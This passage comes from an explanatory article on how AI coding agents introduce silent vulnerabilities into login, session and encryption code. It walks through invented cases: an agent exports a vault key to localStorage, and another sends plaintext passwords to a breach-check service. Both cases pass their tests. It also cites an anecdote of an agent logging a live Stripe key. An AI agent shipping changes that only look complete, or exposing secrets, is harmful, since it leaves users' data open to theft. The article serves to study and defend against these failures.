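# Failures of AI coding agents in authentication, session handling and encryption code

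## What login, session and encryption code must guarantee, and how a coding agent changes it

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model reads a code repository, edits its files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until the model marks the task as complete. Developers give them ordinary maintenance work, some of which involves the code that controls who may log in, how long a login lasts and how an application encrypts stored data. An application can still work for every honest user when this code contains a mistake. For example, a shop can still log its customers in even if anyone can forge its login tokens. A change is a silent failure if it passes its functional tests, which check whether chosen inputs give the expected result, but leaves or creates a vulnerability.

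Following one customer of a web shop from login to logout shows what the code must guarantee, which helps explain where silent failures come from.

### From password to session

When the customer types her name and password, the shop checks that she is who she claims to be, which is called authentication. Authorization comes afterwards and determines what she may do, such as see her own orders but nobody else's. *Protecting secrets*, a set of UT Austin course slides, compares the two to an airport, where a passport shows who the traveller is and a boarding pass shows whether she may enter the jet bridge. Code can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a shop's authentication works but its authorization fails if it verifies every password correctly and then displays any order whose number a customer types into the address bar.

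The shop should store a hash of each password rather than the password itself, because anyone who copied the database would have any passwords stored in it. A hash is a value that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. The shop computes it with a key derivation function, which is deliberately slow. The current US federal standard on authentication, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for the password, a salt and a cost factor as inputs. The salt is at least 32 bits long and chosen so that two customers with the same password get different hashes. The cost factor sets how much work each computation takes. At login, the server repeats the computation with the stored salt and compares the results. A thief with the database has to repeat the computation for every guess at every customer's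 password. NIST also recommends a further step with a secret key, which makes guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret. The shop stores this key apart from the hashes, preferably in dedicated hardware.

Key derivation functions vary in how much they slow down a thief who is guessing passwords. A retrospective from USENIX, a computing research association, marks MD5crypt (1994) as not recommended. It lists bcrypt (1999) as having an adjustable work factor, and scrypt (2009) as having both that and memory-hardness, which means each guess needs a sizeable block of memory. Memory-hardness hinders attackers who use graphics cards, which compute many guesses in parallel but have little memory for each. For the newer function Argon2id, Copes's *Hashes, passwords, and MACs* gives the current minimum set by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community publisher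 of security guidance, as 19 MiB of memory, two iterations and a parallelism of one. At that setting, running a thousand guesses at once takes about 20 GB of memory.

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next. Once the password matches, the shop's server therefore starts a session, the state that lets it recognise the customer on later requests. MDN's *Session management*, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, describes the usual design, in which the server keeps a record of the session, generates a random session identifier and gives the browser a copy to return with each request. The server accepts this identifier in place of the password, so it treats anyone who presents it as the customer.

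So the identifier must be hard to guess. NIST's *Session Management*, the session chapter of the same standard, requires at least 64 random bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. If 100,000 customers are logged in and an attacker tries 10,000 identifiers a second, he will need nearly 600 years on average to find a valid one. The server must also issue a new identifier at every login. Otherwise an attacker can pick an identifier, send a customer a link that contains it, wait for her to log in and then use her session without having to guess or steal anything. This attack is called session fixation.

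### Cookies, timeouts and logout

Browsers usually hold the session identifier in a cookie, a small value that the browser stores for a site and attaches to requests to that site. Three flags help protect the cookie. HttpOnly hides it from JavaScript, so a malicious script that an attacker injects into the shop's page through cross-site scripting (XSS) cannot read it and send it away. Secure restricts the cookie to encrypted HTTPS connections. SameSite limits when the browser attaches the cookie to requests that come from other sites. This helps defend against cross-site request forgery, in which a page on the attacker's site makes the customer's browser send an order or a password change to the shop. NIST requires Secure and recommends the other two. None of the flags gives complete protection. For example, MDN points out that a malicious script can still send requests from inside the customer's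 browser, which attaches the HttpOnly cookie as usual.

Developers can use browser storage instead of cookies, and JavaScript can read and write it directly. The W3C (2015), which sets web standards, defined two forms: `sessionStorage`, which gives each window its own copy, and `localStorage`, which windows share and which persists after the session ends. Neither has an equivalent of the HttpOnly cookie flag, which is why NIST advises against putting session secrets in local storage.

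Sessions also have to end, and NIST describes two timeouts for this. The overall timeout runs from the last login, and the inactivity timeout runs from the user's last action. The limits depend on how much assurance the service needs. At the lowest level, NIST recommends at most 30 days overall and doesn't require an inactivity limit. At the middle level, it recommends at most 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity. At the highest level, it requires an overall limit of 12 hours and recommends an inactivity limit of 15 minutes. The server has to enforce these limits, since a cookie's expiry date only tells the browser when to discard its copy. NIST also recommends that session secrets that work for anyone who holds them should not survive a browser restart, though MDN notes that many sites use persistent cookies. A request to stop logging users out so often conflicts with this advice.

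At logout, the server must delete or invalidate its record of the session. If the code only removes the cookie from the browser, the user sees the login page and reasonably assumes she has logged out, but anyone who copied the session identifier earlier can still use it to access her account.

These errors have standard names and numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A07:2025* describes as a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities. Session fixation is CWE-384, a session that fails to expire is CWE-613, a session cookie without Secure is CWE-614, and one without HttpOnly is CWE-1004. Researchers often count failures by these numbers.

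### Signed tokens

Some services keep no session record. They hand the browser a signed token that contains the session state, most often a JSON Web Token (JWT), and check the signature whenever it comes back. A JWT has a header, which names the signing algorithm, a payload, which holds claims such as "user 4172, role customer, expires 15:00", and a signature. With the common algorithm HS256, the server computes the signature like this:

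```
signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, encode(header) + "." + encode(payload))
```

HMAC is a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on both the message and a secret key. According to UT Austin, a plain hash would not be enough because an attacker who edited the message could recompute the hash. The encoding step only makes the text safe to transmit, so anyone who holds a token can read its payload.

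This scheme depends on keeping the signing secret private. Anyone who has the secret can write "user 1, role administrator" into a payload, compute a valid signature and send the result. Every server that uses the secret to check signatures will accept it, without a password or a stolen session. An attacker can impersonate any customer this way, including those who have never logged in, whereas a stolen session identifier exposes only one customer. Other algorithms sign with a private key and check with a public key, and leaking the private key carries the same risk.

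Faulty token checks can let an attacker in without the signing secret. The JWT format permits tokens with no signature, and MDN notes that some libraries accepted them in the past, so an attacker could write any payload and declare it unsigned. *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) lists two relevant level 1 requirements from OWASP's verification standard: servers must refuse the "none" algorithm and enforce the expiry time. Revoking a token is harder because the server has no session record to delete at logout, so a copied token works until it expires. The usual remedy is to pair a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token. The browser exchanges the refresh token for new access tokens at one central point, where the service can refuse them. MDN advises keeping sessions on the server unless the application really needs self-contained tokens.

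### Encryption, and where the key lives

Suppose the shop also lets customers keep private notes and encrypts them. Modern applications mostly use authenticated encryption, with algorithms such as AES-GCM:

```
ciphertext, tag = Encrypt(key, nonce, plaintext)
```

The key must stay secret. The nonce, also called an initialization vector or IV, makes repeated encryptions of the same text produce different results. It can accompany the ciphertext unencrypted, but the code must never use the same nonce twice with the same key, a rule also found in OWASP's *Cryptographic practices*. The authentication tag works like the message code above. The decrypting program checks the tag before releasing any plaintext and rejects the message if the ciphertext has been altered or the key is wrong. Encryption without a tag hides the text but does not reliably reveal tampering, according to UT Austin's slides.

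Code that makes a key from a password must use a key derivation function. OWASP's *Cryptographic Practices*, another edition of the same guide, warns against using passwords directly as keys and against writing keys into source code, so the key has to be stored somewhere else.

| Where the key lives | What can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Program memory | The running program, and anything able to inspect it | Until the program ends or overwrites it |
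| File on disk | Every process under the same user account, plus backups | Until deletion, and copies may remain |
| Browser storage | Any script running in the site's pages | `sessionStorage`: the window's session; `localStorage`: until something deletes it |
| Operating-system keychain | Programs that the system allows, usually after the user unlocks it | Until someone removes it |
| Server, in a secrets manager or security hardware | Services with permission; some hardware uses the key without ever releasing it | As long as the operator decides |

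Moving a key from one row to another, as a session fix may do, changes who can read the notes even if the encryption function doesn't change. Keys on disk are the easiest to misjudge. UT Austin's slides cover the usual precautions and their limits. Every process the owner runs, including a coding agent, can read a file restricted to its owner. A `.gitignore` entry keeps a file out of commits but not out of backups, logs or build output. A script that deletes its temporary file at the end leaves the file behind if it crashes first.

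### How an agent goes about a change

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual page for the company's coding agent, divides the agent's loop into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model requests a tool call, such as a search, an edit or a test run, and uses the output to decide on the next call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ordinarily ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. In Anthropic's example, a request for a "like" button, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that "it believes works".

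A coding agent might be asked to fix a complaint that customers lose their session whenever they reload the page. It finds the session code, edits it, runs the tests and stops when they pass. It relies on the request, the nearby code and the tests. If the original developer deliberately kept an encryption key in memory and never wrote down why, the agent won't find the reason in any of them.

Projects can record such reasons in context files, with names like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which hold standing instructions for the agent. Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories and found test procedures in 75.9% and anything about security in 14.8%. The related work in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) describes a separate survey of 12,110 rules files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. Most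 projects therefore leave security rules out of the file meant for the agent, though the rules may still appear in a comment or a design document. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of how well agents follow such files, cites earlier work that names the lack of authoritative, project-specific knowledge as a primary cause of agent failures.

A coding agent can typically read whatever its user can read, run installers and scripts, and contact outside services. Any command it runs can therefore read a secret in the working directory, even a command meant to check for leaks.

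### Why passing tests settle so little

A functional test takes a handful of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A security property is a statement about what must never happen, whatever an attacker does:

```
functional tests:   f(x1) = y1,  f(x2) = y2,  ...,  f(xn) = yn
security property:  for every input x and every attacker action a,
                    the forbidden event does not occur
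```

Tests can disprove a security property but cannot prove it, because an attacker can choose an input that the tests don't cover.

Password storage code can pass a functional test and still be insecure. Copes demonstrates Argon2id with two calls, one that returns true for the correct password and one that returns false for a wrong guess. A fast hash without a salt would return the same answers, but a stolen database would be far easier to crack. Similarly, the obvious test for logout clicks the button and looks for the login page. OWASP's *Testing for logout functionality*, from an older edition of its testing guide, has the tester save the session cookie, log out, restore the old cookie and reload a protected page. If the page opens, the server did not end the session. This test is hardly longer than the first, but somebody has to think of checking that the server ends the session, and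 the test covers only one attack on a few pages.

Human developers face the same difficulty and made the same errors before today's agents existed. OWASP's *A07:2021* (2021) already listed weakly hashed passwords, identifiers reused after login and sessions that survive logout. In *Please Stop Using Local Storage*, Degges complained of finding a new website with sensitive user information in local storage almost every day. A failure rate for agents is therefore hard to interpret without a rate for people on the same task. However, people who have worked on a project for years may remember why the key was in memory, while an agent has only what someone wrote down.

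## Two worked cases: a session fix that stores a key and a leak check that sends out secrets

Suppose a password vault runs in the browser, and nobody wrote down why its encryption key stays in memory. Two ordinary requests to an agent are enough to expose the vault's contents: one to stop logging users out, and one to warn them about leaked passwords. Both cases are invented, but people have shipped mistakes similar to both, and those real examples help to judge how serious each one is.

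### A vault that locks on every reload

The user opens the vault with a master password. The page uses a key derivation function to turn the password into an encryption key, then decrypts the encrypted entries that the server sends. The server never receives the key. The page holds the key in a JavaScript variable, which a reload clears, so the user has to type the master password again.

```js
let vaultKey = null;                        // exists only in this page's memory

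async function unlock(password) {
  vaultKey = await deriveKey(password, salt, false);
}
```

The `false` makes the key non-extractable. The browser will encrypt and decrypt with such a key but refuses to hand its bytes to JavaScript.

Users complain, and a developer asks the agent to stop the vault logging people out when they reload the page. The agent finds the cause quickly and writes this:

```js
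async function unlock(password) {
  vaultKey = await deriveKey(password, salt, true);
  const raw = await crypto.subtle.exportKey("raw", vaultKey);
  localStorage.setItem("vaultKey", toBase64(raw));
}

async function restore() {                  // runs on every page load
  const saved = localStorage.getItem("vaultKey");
  if (saved) vaultKey = await importKey(fromBase64(saved));
}
```

The agent had to change `false` to `true`, because `exportKey` fails on a non-extractable key. A reviewer who doesn't know what that argument does could easily take the edit for plumbing. The agent also adds a test:

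```js
test("vault stays open after a reload", async ({ page }) => {
  await unlockVault(page, "test master password");
  await page.reload();
  await expect(page.getByText("My first entry")).toBeVisible();
});
```

The test failed on the old code and passes on the new code. The older tests pass too, since a wrong password still fails to open the vault and the encryption function hasn't changed. Every check available to the agent indicates that the task is finished.

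A developer who wants to save an encryption key isn't necessarily being careless, because keeping it only in memory can make people lose their data. In *Encrypted chats permanently bricked after PC crash*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Antigravity coding tool reports losing four conversations. The encrypted files were still on disk, but the user concluded that the keys were lost when the process ended. The user asks Google to derive the key from the user's account or save it in the Windows credential store. The risk of saving a key depends on where the new copy is stored.

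### What the stored copy exposes

Even before the change, a hostile script on the page could read decrypted entries off the screen while the vault was open, or record the master password as the user typed it. But it had to be running at one of those moments, and it couldn't copy the key. Now calling `localStorage.getItem("vaultKey")` returns the key from any page of the site, even when the user isn't using the vault. The script can also request the encrypted entries through the user's session, so the attacker can decrypt everything on his own machine. He can do the same with any later copy of the vault until the user changes the key.

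The security firm Zealynx reported a real case of this in a 2025 penetration test of an application that kept its users' private signing keys in `localStorage`. A single injected script, compromised third-party script or malicious browser extension could have taken the keys, allowing the attacker to sign transactions and withdraw funds.

Auditors don't always rate such a finding as severe. Zellic's *Cleartext password in the browser's session storage* describes the Pontem Aptos Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet that saved the user's password in plaintext each time the user created or unlocked a wallet. Zellic rated the impact high but the likelihood and overall severity low. According to Zellic, an attacker would have needed physical access to the machine or a cross-domain exploit, and the wallet deleted the password after five minutes of inactivity. The invented vault has no such time limit.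 The wallet's developers responded by encrypting the password before storing it, and planned to remove it from storage later. Encryption alone would have been a weak permanent fix, because it protects the password only from an attacker who cannot also read the encryption key, which has to be stored somewhere too. Neither firm attributes the faulty code to an AI agent.

An attacker can also get the key from disk, because browsers write `localStorage` to files in the user's profile. Someone who steals a laptop without disk encryption, for example, can read it. Using `sessionStorage` instead would only have shortened the time the key was exposed.

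The key can also remain in the browser after logout. The vault's existing logout function sets `vaultKey` to `null` and ends the session on the server, which was enough when there was only one copy of the key. It doesn't delete the new copy in `localStorage`, so `restore()` loads that copy the next time anyone opens the page in that browser. Reading the vault also requires the encrypted entries, which the server won't deliver without a login, though the application may cache them on the device. But an attacker who steals the entries from the server a month later can decrypt them with the leftover key. The usual logout test still passes because it checks for the login page. Deleting the stored key in the logout function would help users who log out, but not those who simply close the browser.

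Some products leave a key behind on purpose. Passwork's *Browser local storage*, documentation for a commercial password manager, explains that an encrypted master key may remain in `localStorage` after logout to make the next login easier. Users can choose "Logout and forget" instead, and administrators can switch the feature off or limit how long a saved key stays valid. Passwork advises against using the feature on shared devices. In the invented case, the key is unencrypted and users have no way to find out that it's there.

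### Other ways to keep the vault open

The agent had several alternatives, and they protect against different people.

| Where the key goes | Survives a reload? | What a hostile script can do | What a copy of the disk gives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `localStorage`, in the clear | Yes | Copy the key at any time | The key | None that the user notices |
| Memory only; ask for the password again | No | Read entries while the vault is open, or record the password | Normally nothing | Retyping the password |
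| Browser database, as a non-extractable key | Yes | Use the key, but not copy it | Possibly the key, from the browser's own files | Code to delete it at logout |
| Browser storage, wrapped with a key that the server holds | Yes | Fetch the server's half and unwrap the key while the session lasts | An encrypted key | A connection to the server |
| Operating-system keychain | Yes, and a restart too | Whatever the application lets the page do | Encrypted data | A desktop program or helper |

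**Asking again** leaves the least data behind, and developers can sometimes make it less frequent by removing the events that clear the key from memory. *Fix: Password Change/Reset Credential Preservation* is a real example from an application that stores SSH credentials, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Previously, changing a password logged the user out and cleared the data key from memory, after which the stored credentials were inaccessible. The fix keeps the session going and leaves the key in memory. This solves the problem without writing the key anywhere new, but it doesn't help when the page reloads.

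The smallest change to the invented vault would have been to use a **non-extractable key**. Browsers can store a key object in IndexedDB, a built-in database, without revealing its bytes to the page, so the agent could have left the extractable setting at `false` and saved the object. A hostile script could still load the object and use it to decrypt every entry, so the current contents of the vault would be no safer. But once the developers removed the script, the attacker could decrypt nothing further, whereas a copied key would keep working. Non-extractability also restricts only JavaScript and doesn't require the browser to protect the key in its files on disk.

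A **wrapped key** is a key that the program has encrypted with another key. Here the page would create a random wrapping key and divide the pieces between two places:

```
wrapped = Encrypt(wrapping_key, nonce, vault_key)

browser storage keeps:   wrapped
server session keeps:    wrapping_key
```

After a reload, the page presents its session cookie, fetches the wrapping key and recovers the vault key. At logout or timeout, the server deletes the wrapping key, which makes whatever remains on the user's disk useless. Someone who steals only the laptop's disk or only the server's session records has half of what he needs. A script inside the page can follow the same steps, so storing the two keys separately does not stop it during a live session.

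The division fails if one party ends up with both halves. *Fix* (thorved, 2025) is a pull request for users who lost their credentials after logging in again through an outside identity provider. It stores each user's data key on the server, encrypted under a system key. A thief who copies only the database gets nothing readable, provided the system key is stored elsewhere, but anyone who controls the running server can decrypt every user's data key. That may be a reasonable trade-off for this application, but it would break the promise of a vault whose server is never supposed to have the key.

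The first version of the same pull request also had a more mundane problem with persisting a key. In reply to a reviewer, thorved agrees that it had a race condition: two simultaneous logins could each generate a data key, and the one the server stored last would replace the other, leaving one session with a key that no longer matched. A test that logs in once and reloads would never trigger this. The excerpted discussion does not show whether an AI tool wrote any of the code.

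In established password managers, the other half is a password the user remembers. According to Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, Bitwarden derives a master key from the user's master password and email address, then generates a random user key that protects the vault. It encrypts the user key under keys derived from the master key and stores the result on its server. An honest but curious server therefore has to guess the master password. A malicious server can also depart from its expected behaviour, and Scarlata and colleagues found 12 such attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane. Most of the 25 recover passwords. One of the Bitwarden attacks removes the repeated computation that slows down guessing, and it needs only one login by the victim. Specialist companies designed these schemes, so a wrapping scheme that an agent improvises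 during a session fix deserves close review even if the idea is sound.

A **keychain** suits desktop applications. The readme of *session.vault*, a credential store for AI coding tools, lists DPAPI on Windows, Keychain on macOS and libsecret on Linux as the common ones. A web page can't call any of them directly. Keychains protect a key well against someone who steals the disk, but less well against malware running as the logged-in user, because on some systems such malware can request the key just as the real application does.

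For the invented vault, the non-extractable key with deletion at logout is probably the most sensible answer to the users' complaint. If stolen laptops are a serious concern, the wrapped key is better. Somebody has to weigh the options, but the request to stop logging people out gave the agent no reason to.

### A leak check that sends the secrets away

The same team now wants the vault to warn users when a saved password has turned up in a data breach. The agent finds a service that answers this question and writes a short function:

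```js
async function hasLeaked(secret) {
  const reply = await fetch(CHECK_URL, {
    method: "POST",
    body: JSON.stringify({ secret }),
  });
  return (await reply.json()).count > 0;
}
```

The test replaces the service with a stand-in that returns a count of 3 for one password and 0 for another. The warning appears for the first and not for the second, so the test passes. It checks only the response, not the request. In production, a user with 200 entries who presses "check all" sends 200 working passwords to another company. HTTPS protects them in transit, but the company's server receives them in plaintext and may keep them in its logs.

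This was once a supported way to use Have I Been Pwned, the best-known service of the kind. The site, run by the security researcher Troy Hunt, lets people check whether their data appears in known breaches, and its Pwned Passwords list covers passwords. Hunt recalls in *Pwned Passwords V3 is Now Live!* that the first version let programs query it with either the plaintext password or a hash. The *Migration Notes* for hibp, a JavaScript library for the service, show that the library submitted plaintext passwords until version 7.0.0. Old code of this sort is still in circulation, and a model may have learned the pattern from it, though that is a guess.

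Some services still accept plaintext passwords. oanor's *Password Breach Check API* describes a third-party interface to the same data that takes the password, its full hash, or the first few characters of the hash. By oanor's account, its server hashes a plaintext password in memory and never stores or logs it, but customers have to take that on trust. The plaintext method also puts the password in the request's web address, which browsers, proxies and servers commonly log. oanor's product page advertises a machine-readable specification so that AI agents can integrate the service. An agent that reads it will find all three methods, any of which would pass the test above.

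### Why a full hash is not enough

Sending a hash looks like an easy repair, and oanor presents it as a way to avoid sending the password at all. It works for some secrets and fails for others. Whoever receives the hash can test guesses against it, just as a thief with a stolen password database can, and Pwned Passwords uses SHA-1, a fast hash without a salt. The security company Quarkslab gives a speed of 50 billion SHA-1 computations a second for one RTX 4090 graphics card. At that rate, trying every possibility takes:

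| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 lowercase letters | 26⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ | About 4 seconds |
| 8 characters from a set of 92 | 92⁸ ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 29 hours |
| Random 128-bit key | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 2 × 10²⁰ years |

People choose predictable passwords, so real guessing is usually faster than the table suggests. If the password is already on a breach list, the service can look up the hash instead of guessing.

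A long random key, such as an API key that a program uses to identify itself, is safe from guessing even when the service has its full hash. But the service can still use the hash to tell when two customers check the same key and, if the key leaks later, to match it to whoever checked it. Hashing does not protect most of the passwords in the vault from guessing, so a developer who tests the feature with a random API key could wrongly conclude that hashing is safe for them too.

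### Looking up a prefix

In February 2018, version 2 of Pwned Passwords introduced a method that reveals much less. The program computes the SHA-1 hash, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long, and sends only the first five. The service returns the remaining 35 characters of every listed hash that starts with those five. The program then checks, on the user's machine, whether the rest of the hash it computed is in the reply.

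Hunt, in *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy with Padding*, works through the password "P@ssw0rd":

```
SHA-1:    21bd12dc183f740ee76f27b78eb39c8ad972a757
sent:     21bd1
matched:  2DC183F740EE76F27B78EB39C8AD972A757:52579
```

The number after the colon is how often the password appeared in the breaches that Hunt had loaded by then. In code, the repair to `hasLeaked` is only slightly longer than the mistake:

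```js
async function hasLeaked(secret) {
  const hash = (await sha1Hex(secret)).toUpperCase();
  const reply = await fetch(RANGE_URL + hash.slice(0, 5));
  const lines = (await reply.text()).split("\r\n");
  return lines.some(line => line.split(":")[0] === hash.slice(5));
}
```

How much this hides depends on how many listed passwords share a prefix. Each hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so five of them divide all hashes into 16⁵ = 1,048,576 groups. Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation* puts the typical group at about 800 hashes, but that figure looks out of date. Hunt, in *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*, reported in November 2025 that 625 million new passwords had made each group about 50% larger. Hunt, in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI*, added another 46 million that December. Those figures allow a rough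 estimate:

```
list before November 2025:   625 million / 0.5        ≈ 1,250 million
list after November:         1,250 + 625              ≈ 1,875 million
list after December:         1,875 + 46               ≈ 1,920 million
hashes per prefix:           1,920,000,000 / 1,048,576  ≈ 1,830
```

Have I Been Pwned's *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026) mentions another 124 million unique passwords. Some were probably on the list already, but if all were new, the average would rise to about 1,950.

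The service therefore sees a prefix that fits nearly two thousand listed passwords and an enormous number of unlisted ones. Hiding one item among many that look the same is called k-anonymity. For a random 12-character password from a set of 92 symbols, the prefix leaves about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ possibilities, too many for it to be of practical help to an attacker. A common password is less protected than the average group size suggests, because the candidates in a group aren't equally likely. In Hunt's example, "P@ssw0rd" had a count of 52,579, while the four neighbouring entries he prints had counts of 1 or 2. An operator who saw the prefix 21bd1 and guessed "P@ssw0rd" would have had a good chance of being right. The user should stop using such a password anyway, but until she does, the lookup has made it easier to guess.

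Two refinements limit what the check still reveals. A program can request replies padded with dummy entries, so that an eavesdropper can't infer the prefix from the size of the encrypted reply. It can also download the whole list and search it offline, so that no request about any particular password leaves the machine. The downloaded list takes up storage and has to be refreshed now and then.

Users may object to a leak check even when it is implemented correctly. Home Assistant, a home-automation system, checks the passwords in its app settings against Pwned Passwords and sends only the five-character hash prefix, according to its *Pwned passwords and secrets*. When the check was introduced, users in the forum thread *Block HA from sending out passwords to third party* objected that the developers had not discussed it with anyone outside their team. Hunt defended the check in *Home Assistant,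 Pwned Passwords and Security Misconceptions*, noting that it had shown many people in the thread that their passwords were weak. The thread's title was wrong about what was sent, but the complaint about consent had some merit. Since Supervisor version 2026.10.3, Home Assistant has left the check off by default. An agent that adds a leak check also decides whether it is on by default, even if the request doesn't mention this.

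### Passbolt used the right protocol

Passbolt, an open-source password manager for teams, adopted the prefix method in 2018. It sent only five characters of the hash, as the service specified. In April 2024, the security audit company Quarkslab showed that anyone who could see those requests could often recover the whole password.

The problem was that Passbolt sent them while the user was still typing, to give immediate feedback. Once the password reached eight characters, the browser extension sent a prefix whenever 300 milliseconds passed after a keystroke without another. Someone who typed no more than about three characters a second therefore triggered a separate lookup for the first 8 characters, the first 9, the first 10, and so on. Each lookup revealed 20 bits of the hash of a string one character longer than the last.

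Quarkslab's calculation compares what the observer doesn't know with what the requests have revealed. A random character from a set of 92 adds about 6.5 bits of uncertainty, while each new prefix removes 20:

| Characters typed | Uncertainty in the password | Revealed so far | Left to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 bits | 20 bits | 32.2 bits |
| 9 | 58.7 bits | 40 bits | 18.7 bits |
| 10 | 65.2 bits | 60 bits | 5.2 bits |
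| 11 | 71.8 bits | 80 bits | None |

After four requests, the observer has enough information to identify the password but still has to compute it. Trying all 11-character passwords would take about 4 × 10²¹ guesses. Quarkslab instead started with the 8-character strings, about 5.1 × 10¹⁵ of them, and kept only those whose hash matched the first prefix, which leaves roughly 4.9 billion. Adding every possible ninth character and filtering by the second prefix reduces these to about 430,000, and repeating this for the tenth character leaves around 38. After the eleventh, the expected number of wrong candidates is about 0.003, so the remaining one is almost certainly the password.

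Quarkslab wrote this search as a module for Hashcat, a password-recovery program. On a laptop with an RTX 2000 graphics card, it would take at most 15 days to recover a random password. Quarkslab estimated that eight RTX 4090 cards, rented for $4 an hour in total, would take five hours and cost about $20. Passwords that people make up take less time. In a demonstration with simulated requests, the laptop recovered the first eight characters of a 17-character password in about six seconds, because they were all lowercase letters. The other nine, mostly punctuation, took 33 milliseconds, so extra length adds almost no protection once the first eight characters are known.

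Only someone who can see the requests can carry out this attack. That includes Have I Been Pwned and Cloudflare, which delivers its traffic, though Quarkslab stressed that it wasn't questioning their good faith. It also includes an employer that inspects its staff's encrypted traffic or runs its own copy of the service. Fast typing makes the attack harder because it leaves gaps in the sequence of prefixes. A missing prefix in the middle multiplies the work for that step by 92, which is manageable, but a missing prefix for the first eight characters requires much more computation. Quarkslab showed that the attack is feasible but did not report that anyone had carried it out.

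Passbolt responded within about a week. Its extension now checks a password only when the user saves it, and only if the password's estimated strength is above 60 bits. Three days after Quarkslab published, Have I Been Pwned added a warning to its documentation about checking passwords character by character. 1Password, another password manager that uses the same service, already waited until the user saved a password to check it.

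Using the right protocol isn't enough. Pwned Passwords protects a single lookup of a single password, but Passbolt made a series of lookups of closely related strings, even though each request was correct on its own. Waiting until the user saves removes most of the danger. Some remains because a person who replaces a leaked password with a slight variation also produces related lookups, which Quarkslab says the researcher Jack Cable had noticed earlier. Passbolt's developers were specialists in password security, and they made this mistake years before today's coding agents. An agent asked to warn users "as they type" could easily repeat it, particularly if it works from code that predates the warning.

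### Planting a marker

One kind of test would catch both invented failures. The tester uses a distinctive fake secret as the master password or saved entry, runs the feature, and then searches everywhere the secret should not be:

```
marker  = "zq7Kp93xvT-planted"
key     = DeriveKey(marker, test_salt)
needles = marker and key, each as plain text or bytes, hexadecimal,
          Base64, URL-encoded and JSON-escaped

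run the feature with marker as the secret
for each place in {browser storage, profile files, logs, outgoing requests}:
    fail if place contains any of the needles
repeat after a reload, after logout and after closing the browser
```

This is straightforward for the leak check because the marker appears in the body of the outgoing request. The tester has to record requests before HTTPS encrypts them, for instance in the browser's developer tools, as Quarkslab did with Passbolt.

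The session fix needs a more careful test because the agent stored the derived key, not the master password. A search for the marker alone would find nothing, and the test would pass. The tester has to know that the derived key is itself a secret, compute it separately with the same salt and settings, and search for it as well.

Encodings are easy to get wrong too. Base64, a common way to write bytes as text, converts three bytes at a time, so the same word looks different depending on where it falls:

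```
"secret"    →  c2VjcmV0
"xsecret"   →  eHNlY3JldA==
"xxsecret"  →  eHhzZWNyZXQ=
```

A search for `c2VjcmV0` finds only the first. The tester needs the characters that stay constant in each of the three alignments.

The search should include logs because agents and developers both add logging while debugging. *6 Ways AI Agents Leak Your Secrets* reports that its author, who promotes a tool against such leaks, asked Claude Code to find out why a payment integration was failing. The agent printed the full HTTP request, including a live secret key for the payment service Stripe, and the key ended up in the conversation history. This is one person's anecdote, but it's a good reason to search the agent's own transcript too, and never to run the test with a real secret.

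The test has considerable blind spots. It finds a copy only in a form that the tester listed:

- **Hashed copies.** If the agent replaces the plaintext with a full SHA-1 hash, the marker vanishes from the traffic and the test passes, although a guessable password is still exposed. The tester can add the marker's SHA-1 hash to the list, but has to think of it.
- **Encrypted copies.** A wrapped key with its other half on the server and an encrypted key stored right beside the key that opens it look equally harmless to the search.
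- **Compressed or divided copies.** Some programs compress requests and storage files, which breaks up the text that the search is looking for.
- **Paths that the test never runs.** An error reporter that sends the contents of memory after a crash will stay silent in a run without a crash.
- **Use without copying.** A hostile script that decrypts the vault with a non-extractable key leaves no copy of the key to find.

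Passbolt's requests would also have passed, because the five hexadecimal characters in each looked nothing like the password. Adding the hash prefix of every partly typed marker to the list would catch them. It would also cause false alarms, since a given five-character string appears by chance about once in every million random hexadecimal characters.

A test of outgoing traffic is more reliable if it specifies what may be sent rather than what may not. For the leak check, the test can require exactly one request per saved password, with a five-character hash prefix in the address, an empty body and nothing else. That rejects the plaintext and the full hash, even in encodings nobody thought of, as well as Passbolt's repeated lookups as the user types. But whoever writes the test must already know that the lookup should happen once, after the user has finished typing, and Have I Been Pwned's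 documentation didn't warn developers about that until 2024.

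## Experiments in which agents build login systems from scratch

The vault and the leak check are invented examples, so they show how a silent failure can happen but not how often agents cause one. Several researchers and security companies have tried to measure this by asking agents to build whole applications with a login. These experiments are fairly easy to run because every agent can start from the same prompt. They don't test the main difficulty of the vault case, where the agent broke an unwritten assumption, because a new application has few earlier assumptions to break.

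### What agents build when nobody mentions security

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five AI coding assistants for a small web application in Flask, a framework for the programming language Python. It needed a landing page, a registration page, a login page and a dashboard for logged-in users. The assistants were Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the free version of Cursor, OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot with two different models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Each worked from four prompts:

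- The basic prompt asked for a clean, simple, production-ready login system and didn't mention security.
- The secure prompt was the same text with the word "secure" added.
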